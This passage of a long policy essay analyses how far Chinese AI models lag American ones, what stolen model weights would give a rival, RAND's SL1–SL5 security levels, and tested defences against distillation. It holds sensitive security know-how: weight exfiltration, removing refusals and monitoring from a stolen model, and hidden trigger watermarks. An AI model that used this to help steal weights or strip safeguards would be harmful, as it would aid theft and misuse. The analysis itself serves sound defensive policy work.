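Developers can also train for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Training for the public tests could explain this difference, but so could private tests that cover harder or less familiar work. The extra four months therefore don't directly measure how much developers game the tests.

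Artificial Analysis changed its main index in late October, adding more private tests as well as research and realistic software tasks. K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the old version and ranked fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that, among the leading models, only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of it, with 58. By early December, K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the new version and ranked twelfth, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, so the new tests explain only part of its fall in rank.

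Estimates of the lag also differ because they use different dates. K3.1 Pro went on sale 12 days before Moonshot published its weights, so Raschka's figure of 64 days would have been 52 if he had used the sale date. American companies also finish models some time before selling them. Anthropic's employees, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. scaling01 thinks that longer safety testing at American companies could add about a month to the true lag. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have used private models to reach the same scores before the dates he counted from. All of these figures therefore understate how far a Chinese developer is behind the best model that exists, which may not yet be on sale.

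### Whether the gap will widen or close

Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold Chinese companies back. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may be widening. Epoch is less sure about the longer run, because Chinese developers may smuggle or rent more chips and China's own chipmakers may catch up.

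*美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), by the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), gives further reasons to expect a wider gap. 祁 argues that stronger American models used to help Chinese developers by giving them better models to distill, but that American companies are now closing off that help while using the same models to speed up their own research. 祁 cites an estimate by the testing organization METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, probably mainly because of AI's use in research. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

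The research feedback loop is the most important of these arguments and the least certain. In September, before METR's estimate, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that the companies' published figures were not strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. But the gap would widen if the leader's research sped up more than the followers' did, even without becoming self-sustaining. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may also gain an advantage from reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their many users.

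People who expect the gap to close can point to recent trends. In July, the trend lines on Artificial Analysis's old index showed Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027, though the lines on the ECI never crossed. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6 percent gap in scores in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. Percentage gaps can shrink because the leading models have few questions left to get right, so they are weaker evidence than a lag in months.

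So far, measurements on a constant scale do not show the gap widening. R1 was 130 days behind when DeepSeek released its weights, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. The case for a wider gap rests mostly on recent changes, including the crackdown on distillation, and K3.1 Pro came out too early to show their full effect.

### What a steady lag proves about theft

The steady lag is good evidence that a rival can follow released models without stealing their weights, since no such theft is publicly known. It is not conclusive, because the lag reflects everything a developer has had access to, including anything stolen. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown and those derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage.

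A steady lag is also poor evidence of independence. A developer that relies on its own research and one that relies on Claude's answers can have the same lag as long as Anthropic keeps releasing better models. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer prefer to ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, an experiment nobody has yet run.

A constant lag in months also doesn't mean a constant difference in ability. According to scaling01's July estimates, OpenAI was gaining about 14 ECI points a year and Anthropic about 25. A four-month lag amounts to less than 5 points at OpenAI's rate and more than 8 at Anthropic's. If American progress speeds up, Chinese developers could stay the same number of months behind while the weights they lack become more valuable to them.

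## What stolen weights would add

A rival that stays a few months behind the leader without theft could still close that gap by stealing the leader's weights, and it could also get models that customers can't buy. Whether strict security is worthwhile depends on what it would protect and what it would require of a company. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024, gives the most detailed account of those requirements. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 people from AI companies, the security industry and government, and identified 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights.

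### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one class and all the weaker ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same classes. The budgets in the table are the attackers'.

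| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest operation in the class | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
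| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5, the highest level, would stop most operations of its class. Whether a company needs SL4 or SL5 depends on how badly a foreign state wants its model. The most capable states can run more than 100 operations of the SL4 class a year, and a leading AI model could easily be among the targets. They can run only a handful of the SL5 class, so a company needs SL5 only if its model is one of a state's top targets.

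Some of the measures at SL4 would leave researchers free to use the model. One is a limit, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about four kilobytes, so a five-terabyte model contains as much data as 1.25 billion such answers. A machine limited to sending out text at a normal rate would need a very long time to leak the whole file. Another is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area where it does the calculations, so that even the data centre's operators cannot read them. RAND's experts agreed that this would be a major improvement, but in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

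At SL5, companies would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Those copies are the hardest to protect. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would let answers out but not the weights, and concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". Companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

### The cost in money and research speed

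RAND did not estimate the monetary cost of any level, but it says cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next and some SL5 measures could take years. A company would have to rethink how it builds data centres, buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers, and physically protect key employees.

How much security would slow research is also unknown, but RAND is clearer about where the slowdown would begin. Many organisations already take most of the measures at the lower levels. SL4 requires organisations to sacrifice significantly more productivity and convenience than SL3, and to let the security team overrule other departments. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a fault that had stopped an important service.

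The experts disagreed most about these expensive measures. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most determined states. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided over hardware limits on outgoing data, which some considered cheap and extremely useful and others considered ineffective and very damaging to normal work. Claims that heavy security would halve the pace of research, or barely slow it, are therefore guesses.

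### Where companies stood in 2026

Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI security, pointed out in her talk *Security* that companies do not publish their security level. She said that researchers at some AI companies still had weights on their own laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. RAND's requirements for SL2 include keeping weights off laptops.

Anthropic has been unusually open about how hard the higher security levels are to reach. Its earlier safety policy promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company changed its approach in 2026, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind. GovAI gives one of RAND's security levels as an example of such a commitment. Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling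 Policy v3*, also cites RAND's conclusion that protection against the strongest states is not yet possible.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every company should do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) notes that Anthropic's recommendations for the industry name SL4 and include protection against insiders up to the chief executive. He finds it surprising that Anthropic does not at least aim to meet them. If a company that takes theft this seriously will not commit to SL4 unless its competitors do too, it must expect SL4 to require a good deal of time or money.

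The tools that RAND hoped for in 2024 are still unfinished. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists what the field should work on. The specialists ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and tamper-proof hardware for weights eighth. The paper discloses that three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations.

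*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version of a standard for the top security level, appeared in May. It draws on US government rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. According to its abstract, AI developers need security standards designed for their own data centres and for productivity. The standard can help a company plan a secure building, but much work remains before the building exists.

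### Thefts and leaks so far

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), stated that no theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have come to light in 2026 either. In the best-known thefts, the OpenAI break-in of 2023 and Linwei Ding's theft of Google's chip files, the thieves took things other than weights. Ding was the first person found guilty of economic espionage in a case about AI, according to Toner.

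Weights have leaked, however. RAND wrote in 2024 that the weights of one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered. It cited a Meta language model that spread online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. No public evidence suggests that a foreign state caused either leak. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that as far as its writer understood, the weights had not leaked with the code.

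In November 2026 an anonymous user, burner22, claimed to be publishing an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters on *numbat*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *numbat* argues that the files are genuine because the leaked Claude Code source uses "numbat" as the name of a future model, the design is what one would expect, and the numbers in the files are consistent with one another.

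None of this shows where the files came from. Anybody could have read the name in the leaked code. The design combines DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention with layers much like those in Kimi K3, so an engineer could have put it together from published Chinese papers. A simple program could fill 7.7 terabytes with meaningless numbers in a valid format and write a matching training log. The page also says that, to run this copy on Amazon's chips, Anthropic stored it in a number format that Nvidia devised, which is an odd choice. A convincing test would be to load the complete model and see whether it predicts text unusually well. Without such a result, Numbat is not evidence of a theft.

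The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that there have been none. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. A state that had stolen a model would also have strong reasons to use it secretly.

### What a thief would get

| | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| The result | An imitation on the distiller's own base model | An exact copy |
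| Probabilities and hidden reasoning | Little or nothing, unless the distiller gets around the API | Everything |
| Models not on sale | No | Yes |
| Changes | Only to the student | Any kind |
| Refusals and monitoring | Apply to every request | The thief can remove both |
| Time before use | Weeks or months of collecting and training | Only the time to get the model running |
| Chips to train a model this good | Needed | Not needed |
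| Chips to run it | Needed | Needed |
| Knowledge of how to build the next one | Little | Some |

The clearest advantage of stealing weights is access to unreleased models. A thief who got into the right system could take Mythos 5, which Anthropic does not sell to the public, as easily as a publicly available model, and would probably prefer it.

A thief can also train the model further. Xiaomi's distillation worked best when the teachers were further-trained copies of the student, and a distiller of Claude has no such copies. Someone with Claude's weights could make as many as they liked, train each in a different field, and merge the results.

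Safeguards matter most in dangerous fields such as cybersecurity. Someone who stole Fable's weights could run the model without the safeguards that spoiled Z.ai's cybersecurity data. Anthropic would also have no account to close and no record of the requests. Nearly everything the public knows about how Chinese companies use Claude comes from such records.

Finally, a thief could use the model for AI research immediately. Alibaba already used Claude to help research new model designs, but Anthropic could ban its accounts and read its questions. With stolen weights, a developer could keep its research private while using an American company's best internal model.

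### What a thief would still lack

Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it. Nvidia's H20 chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 53 of them can just hold a five-terabyte model, though a working system needs somewhat more. Pretraining a model like Kimi K3 in 100 days would take about 48,000 H20s. A small organisation could therefore run a stolen model for its own purposes. Ten thousand H20s would hold almost 190 copies, each handling many requests at once. That is plenty for a research laboratory but far too little to serve hundreds of millions of customers.

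The thief would also not know how to build a successor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights provide an immediate ability, while stolen algorithmic secrets provide the capacity to build frontier models, though they note that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. The file would not contain the training data, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, or what the company learned from failed experiments. The thief might improve the stolen model with further training, but would have to do much of the research for the next generation independently.

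### Ten months or four

The benefit of theft to a rival can be expressed in months:

months gained = lag behind released models + lead of the best internal model over released ones

The following figures are hypothetical. In the first case, the rival trails released models by seven months, and the American company's best internal model is three months ahead of anything on sale. In the second, the rival trails by four months and the company has no internal lead. The seven-month lag is close to Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023, and the four-month lag is close to its average for open-weight models in early 2026. The last two rows convert the months into points on Epoch's capability index, using the rates at which OpenAI and Anthropic were improving in July 2026.

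| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Lag behind released models | 7 months | 4 months |
| Internal lead | 3 months | 0 months |
| Gain from theft | 10 months | 4 months |
| Gain at 14 points a year | 12 points | 5 points |
| Gain at 25 points a year | 21 points | 8 points |

The gain could be as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in the second case, and more than twice as large in the first. It is a one-time gain, because the American company keeps improving its models after the theft.

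Distillation and independent research can shorten only the lag behind released models. Even if they eliminated that lag, the gain from theft would still be three months in the first case, though it would be zero in the second. The substitution claim is therefore weaker the longer companies hold back their best models. An internal lead of zero is unrealistic, since companies test models before selling them. With an internal lead of six weeks, as for Mythos Preview, and the 93-day lag measured in early December, the gain would be about four and a half months, much closer to the second case than the first. The gain would be larger for a model that a company never sells.

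### Why AGI timelines matter

People who disagree about weight security often agree on roughly how many months theft would save, but not on what could happen in those months. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that the heads of the leading companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields, within two to five years. She added that many researchers and executives think AI could speed up AI research until progress becomes self-reinforcing.

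In that case the months gained could multiply. Suppose the stolen model makes the thief's research twice as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose also that the thief's own models would have sped up research by a factor of 1.2 at first, rising steadily to 2 after ten months, for an average of 1.6. Over those ten months, the thief does 2 × 10 = 20 months' worth of unassisted research with the stolen model, and would have done 1.6 × 10 = 16 without it. The theft yields four extra months of research that the thief keeps.

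With a four-month lag and the same rate of improvement, the thief's own models would start at a speed of 1.68 and average 1.84. The two totals are then 8 and 7.36 months, a difference of less than three weeks. Reducing the lag from ten months to four therefore cuts this lasting gain by more than 80 percent. Good substitutes for theft make theft much less valuable even if AI accelerates research.

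However, they have another reason to care about a few months. If AGI arrives soon, the leading company might want to use its lead to test a dangerous model before building a stronger one. That would be hard to do if a rival had the same model. Some of them therefore want SL5 security in place before AI research accelerates sharply, and stronger security soon after.

People who give the gain less weight doubt one or more steps of this argument. Faster research needs chips for experiments, so a thief short of chips may have more good ideas than it can test. Progress may also stay gradual, with no moment at which being ahead decides much, in which case a rival that saves four months gains only those four months. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer spending on resilience partly because they hold such a view.

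Short timelines also don't clearly support SL5 in particular. If AGI is two years away and some of its measures take years to build, a company that starts now may finish too late. That favours measures the company can take quickly, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights.

### Should algorithmic secrets come first?

The best argument for protecting algorithmic secrets before weights is that the secrets stay useful longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, ten months' worth of secrets would let a rival get about 2.5 times as much out of its chips, and it could apply them to every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's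 ratings of answers to help train a model. Someone who stole this method before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made every later model more useful.

A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would still have the equivalent of only a quarter of them after a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. It might also achieve that gain on its own. Moonshot reports an improvement of the same size between K2 and K3, though some of it came from better data. Methods spread when researchers change jobs, and competitors can often work out a method once they know it exists. The claim that rivals have substitutes for theft therefore applies at least as well to algorithmic secrets as to weights.

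Secrets are also much harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its employees know its methods and discuss them at lunch. At the highest level of security that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers would do all their sensitive work on site, face travel restrictions and perhaps live there, and nobody could work on more than one of the most secret projects. New ideas often come from combining projects, so this separation could lose a company more of its lead than it protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which secrets companies should guard. Because weights are easier to guard, most companies have good reason to start with them, even if some of their methods are more valuable.

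### Thieves other than Chinese developers

The substitution claim concerns companies with strong research teams and thousands of chips. Criminal gangs, terrorist groups and most governments have neither, so they cannot distill Claude into a frontier model or invent a cheaper way to train one. But they could run a stolen model, because that takes only a few dozen chips, which a well-funded gang could obtain. North Korea would be an obvious candidate to steal one, since it allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, according to figures RAND cites.

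These groups have a different substitute, open-weight models. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and train it not to refuse requests, so they would gain little by stealing a model of similar ability. The danger is that they steal a model with abilities that open models lack, such as exploiting software flaws, where K3 is weak. American companies have withheld some models because of their abilities in this area. If DeepSeek's new policy leads it to withhold weights too, open models will be weakest in the areas where theft could do the most harm.

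Chinese companies' success at catching up is therefore a poor reason to neglect protection against criminals and disloyal employees, which is the purpose of SL3 in RAND's scheme. It is much more relevant to the expensive step from SL3 to SL4 and SL5, which are mainly meant to stop states like China. Even then, weights stolen by a state may reach others, because thieves can sell or lose what they steal and the company can't recall the copies.

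## Limiting what rivals can learn from

Distillation can replace theft only if rivals can get useful answers from the model they want to copy. American companies can make distillation harder by hiding or altering part of their models' output, or by keeping their best models off the market. Researchers have tested hiding and altering output in small experiments. The main evidence on withholding models comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never sold to the general public.

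### Hiding the reasoning

Google at first let people read Gemini's reasoning traces but soon began hiding them. Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects that Google did this because it feared distillation. Most companies now show customers a summary of the reasoning or only the answer, so it matters how much a student model can learn from each.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues tested this in *The Distillation Game* (2026) with three commercial models as teachers: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They tested the student, Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B, on GSM8K (school math word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The scores are percentages.

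| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and bare answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini's reasoning | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Claude's reasoning | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| GPT's reasoning | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The jump on GSM8K is probably less impressive than it looks. A model of this size can usually solve more than one school math problem in a hundred, so the untrained student presumably failed mostly because it didn't format its answers as the test required. On the harder problems, training on the commercial models' reasoning raised the student's score by only 1 to 5 points over training on answers alone.

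The student learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but it still improved noticeably. It generally learned least from bare answers. Showing only summaries therefore makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared nine defences using two of Alibaba's Qwen models, a teacher with 14 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion. The teacher answered 10,000 questions in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang then altered the answers in a different way for each defence and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the student on the result. The table gives the baseline and the defences that changed the answers most. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how well the teacher itself did at mathematics with each defence in place.

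| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Deliberate mistakes in 30 percent of answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Cutting answers off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Showing only the final answer | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Only the bare answers did much harm to the student model's mathematical ability, leaving it worse than before any training. Jiang attributes this to the model having learned to skip the intermediate steps.

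The teacher's score casts some doubt on this result. Removing the working from a solution should not change whether the final answer is right, yet the teacher's score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 percent. The software that removed the working may often have removed or garbled the answer as well. If it did the same to the training data, the student learned from many useless answers, and part of its decline came from those answers rather than from the missing reasoning. The 31.4 percent therefore probably overstates how well hiding the reasoning protects a model.

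No defence hurt the student model's programming. Jiang suggests that this is because a program contains its own reasoning, so a student can learn the method from the code. The student was also already good at programming and may have had little left to learn from these exercises. Still, the result is bad news for American companies, because the campaigns against Claude largely targeted software engineering, and companies can't withhold the code from customers who pay for a working program.

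### Altering the reasoning

Other researchers leave the reasoning visible but try to make it poor training material. Allouah and colleagues did this by mixing the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model that stands in for the student. For each possible next word, the software calculates:

mixed score = (teacher's probability)^(1 − γ) × (small model's probability)^γ

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 80 percent and another 20 percent, while the small model gives them 10 and 90 percent. At γ = 0.65, the first word scores 0.8^0.35 × 0.1^0.65 = 0.21 and the second scores 0.2^0.35 × 0.9^0.65 = 0.53. After the scores are scaled to add up to 1, the first word's probability is only 28 percent. The defence suppresses words that the teacher would write and a weaker model would not, because a student model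 can learn most from them. Suppressing them also makes the teacher's answers worse.

In the experiment on GSM8K, the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87 to 82 percent and made it take 1.6 times as long to answer. A student that trained on everything it received scored 39 percent, compared with 57 percent without the defence. An earlier method, antidistillation sampling, lowered the student's score to 34 percent but nearly tripled the teacher's answering time. Both defences lost most of their effect against a determined opponent.

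*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) achieved a much larger effect by having a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning. An AI model developed the rewriter's instructions by trial and error. It proposed several versions, the researchers trained small students on the text each version produced, and the AI model used the students' scores to propose better ones. The best instruction cut the accuracy of students with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters by up to 61 percent. The teacher's accuracy improved because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes.

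That improvement would be hard to repeat with a frontier model. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter 120 billion, whereas Anthropic has no model much stronger than its best one to correct that model's mistakes. Allouah and colleagues examined the GSM8K examples that the project had published and found that the rewriter had cut the median reasoning trace from 240 words to 2, so the defence mostly consisted of showing answers without reasoning.

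*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes altering only the answers a company sends to suspected distillers, to spare honest customers. The researchers measured how a model's internal activity differs, on average, between answering normally and answering in an awkward style. Adding that difference while the model writes pushes it towards the style. The styles included pointless digressions, dense jargon, and false starts that the model later corrects, and the final answers mostly stayed right. Student models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, trained on these answers, did about 6 to 12 percent worse on mathematics tests. The researchers concede that a capable opponent can largely undo the damage.

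The method also requires the company to recognize distillers reliably. When the researchers altered only half of the training answers, the student models did about as well as those trained only on normal answers. Resellers mix distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so a company would have to choose between missing many distillers and sending digressions and false starts to the other customers.

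Rewriting may be more useful for proving distillation than for preventing it. Ma and colleagues hid a pairing of a trigger phrase and a response in 10 percent of the teacher's solutions, then checked whether students had learned it. With five questions, they identified a marked 8-billion-parameter student in all 100 trials, with no false alarms. They identified a marked 3-billion-parameter student 55 percent of the time with five questions and 99 percent of the time with twenty.

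This could supply the proof of training that was missing in the dispute over DeepSeek. But the student models in the experiment learned from a single teacher model. A developer that mixes Claude's answers with a lot of other data might weaken the mark without trying to.

All of these students were far smaller than Kimi K3, and the experiments do not show whether large students would lose more or less accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that more capable students lost more, but in Ngo and Chattopadhyay's experiments the strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost less than most of the others. Nearly all the tests used mathematics problems or short programming exercises, and none involved an agent working through a long software job.

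### What an open API gives away

Most of these defences make the product worse for customers. Customers cannot check reasoning they cannot see, and deliberate mistakes or jargon make the output less useful. Hiding the reasoning harms them least, because a commercial model can still work through the problem privately before it answers. But a company cannot hide everything an agent does. Customers need the files the agent edited and usually want to know which commands it ran, and a distiller can save all of that.

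Lambert concluded in February 2026 that completely preventing rivals from distilling a model through scattered accounts "seems almost impossible" and that restricting chip sales would do far more to slow Chinese developers. He wrote that a company that considered distillation an extreme risk could offer the model only in its own products, with no API, but he did not expect any leading company to give up its API soon. A company that did so would still show its model's answers to anyone with an account, though it might find automated collection easier to spot.

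The realistic aim is therefore to make distillation slower and more expensive, which can still matter when the lead is only a few months. Anthropic estimates that distillers now get 90 to 99 percent less data. If that is right and distillers do not find another way in, a company can probably limit distillation substantially without closing its API.

### Models that customers cannot buy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had an equally good model. This is the clearest case so far of an American company withholding a model much stronger than the ones it sold.

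Chinese developers seemed very close at the time, if one ignored Mythos. A forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, points out that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 53. That suggests a gap of about two months. But the discussion puts the true gap at around six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February. It gives no source for that date, though the date fits with Anthropic's employees having had a version six weeks before the announcement.

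It is hard to say when a Chinese model caught up with Mythos Preview, because few outsiders could test Mythos Preview and the usual measurements of lag count only public models. Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly in June, allows an indirect comparison. Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 in July. In the index that Raschka used, the first public closed model to score as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro came out around September 1, so K3.1 Pro appears to have passed Fable 5 by the time it went on sale in October.

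If Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, Chinese developers caught up between six and seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, about eight months after Anthropic's employees first had it, and at most four and a half months after the release of Fable 5. The lag is then longer when measured from Mythos Preview only because Anthropic had that model earlier, so the difference doesn't show that withholding it slowed anyone down.

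These dates also concern general ability, but Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at hacking. K3 was weak at hacking, and Chinese developers may well have taken longer to catch up in that area.

Anthropic has since started withholding models more broadly. Dario Amodei announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The release pause is meant to prevent misuse, but it also leaves distillers with no new Claude models to learn from. Anthropic has kept its API, as Lambert predicted, but its newest models will no longer automatically appear there.

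The less of a model a company exposes, the less distillation can replace stealing it. In practice, several things weaken this effect:

- Rivals can still distill older models. Anthropic's pause applies to new releases.
- Other companies may sell something similar. Z.ai moved to another American company's model when Fable's safeguards got in its way, and OpenAI and Google have not joined Anthropic's pause. Withholding a model works best when no competitor sells one with the same abilities.
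- Some of a hidden model's ability can reach the public through other models. Lambert says that frontier companies use internal models to write training data for the models they sell. He thinks that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus on sale largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from internal versions of Opus. A rival that distills such a public model learns some of what the hidden one can do.

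Independent research would also continue. In Interconnected, Kevin Xu considered whether delaying or restricting the release of Mythos, Fable or later models would change Chinese developers' position and answered "Not really". Beren also doubts that losing access to American models would slow them much.

Xu and Beren were giving opinions rather than measurements, but Kimi K3 offers some support for them. Moonshot came close to matching Fable 5 with too little access to it for Fable 5's answers to have helped much, though Moonshot may have relied on answers from older models.

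### If American companies slowed down

Measurements of the lag rest on the assumption that American companies keep releasing better models for others to learn from. On December 1, the day after Amodei's announcement, tilmanr and Schaeffer asked how a slowdown would affect the lag. They want American companies to "pace" development, or deliberately slow it to allow more time for safety and security work, even if the United States can't reach an agreement with China. Whether that is wise depends on whether Chinese developers would catch up during the slowdown.

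The answer depends on how much of Chinese developers' ability comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The American sources that tilmanr and Schaeffer list include smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, practice tasks bought for reinforcement learning, researchers returning from American companies, and the use of American models to speed up work.

A simple model shows why this matters. Call the progress that American companies make in a normal month one unit. Suppose that Chinese developers are three units behind and normally advance at the same speed. A share of their progress, h, is homegrown, and the rest rises and falls with American progress. If American companies slow to a fraction, s, of their normal speed, Chinese developers will advance by h + (1 − h) × s units a month. They will therefore gain h × (1 − s) units a month on the Americans:

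months until they catch up = 3 ÷ (h × (1 − s))

With American companies at half speed, the results are:

| Homegrown share of Chinese progress | Chinese progress per month | Time to catch up | Gap if American companies also cut off the derived share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 unit | 6 months | Closes in 6 months |
| 50 percent | 0.75 units | 12 months | Stays at 3 units |
| 25 percent | 0.625 units | 24 months | Widens |

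All three cases look identical before the slowdown, because Chinese developers follow three months behind in each.

Chinese developers could catch up faster than the model suggests. Some of the derived share would not slow down when American companies did, because smuggled chips would go on working and a developer that had not yet learned all it could from existing models could keep distilling them. Chinese developers might also work harder to replace what they lost, for instance by paying experts to write examples. But new ideas may be harder to find without a leader to show which ones work.

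Nobody knows how large the homegrown share is. R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's savings in computing power and K3's design suggest that it is large for the leading Chinese developers. If so, restricting distillation would not give American companies time for a long pause. tilmanr and Schaeffer nonetheless think distillation deserves particular attention among the derived sources, because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to fix. Lambert's doubts about restricting it suggest that it is harder to fix than they think, at least while companies sell their best models to millions of people. Companies could restrict distillation much more easily by not releasing new models.

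In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) is less worried about Chinese developers catching up. Parrack argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not being a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. It can also put more AI to work in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. On this view, American companies could give up some of their lead in models and still be able to regain it.

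Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might break down during the slowdown, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The argument also depends on AI research continuing to need a lot of computing power. If it does, the United States would keep part of its advantage even if a rival stole its model, since a rival with a ninth of the chips could run only about a ninth as many copies.

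How American companies slow down also affects how much there is to steal. If they keep training better models but stop selling them, rivals can't distill the new models and have more reason to steal them. If they train fewer new models, there is less to steal. Anthropic is doing some of each. Its pause on releases makes the weights of any finished but unreleased model more valuable to a thief, while its delay in pretraining pushes back the next model by at least six weeks.
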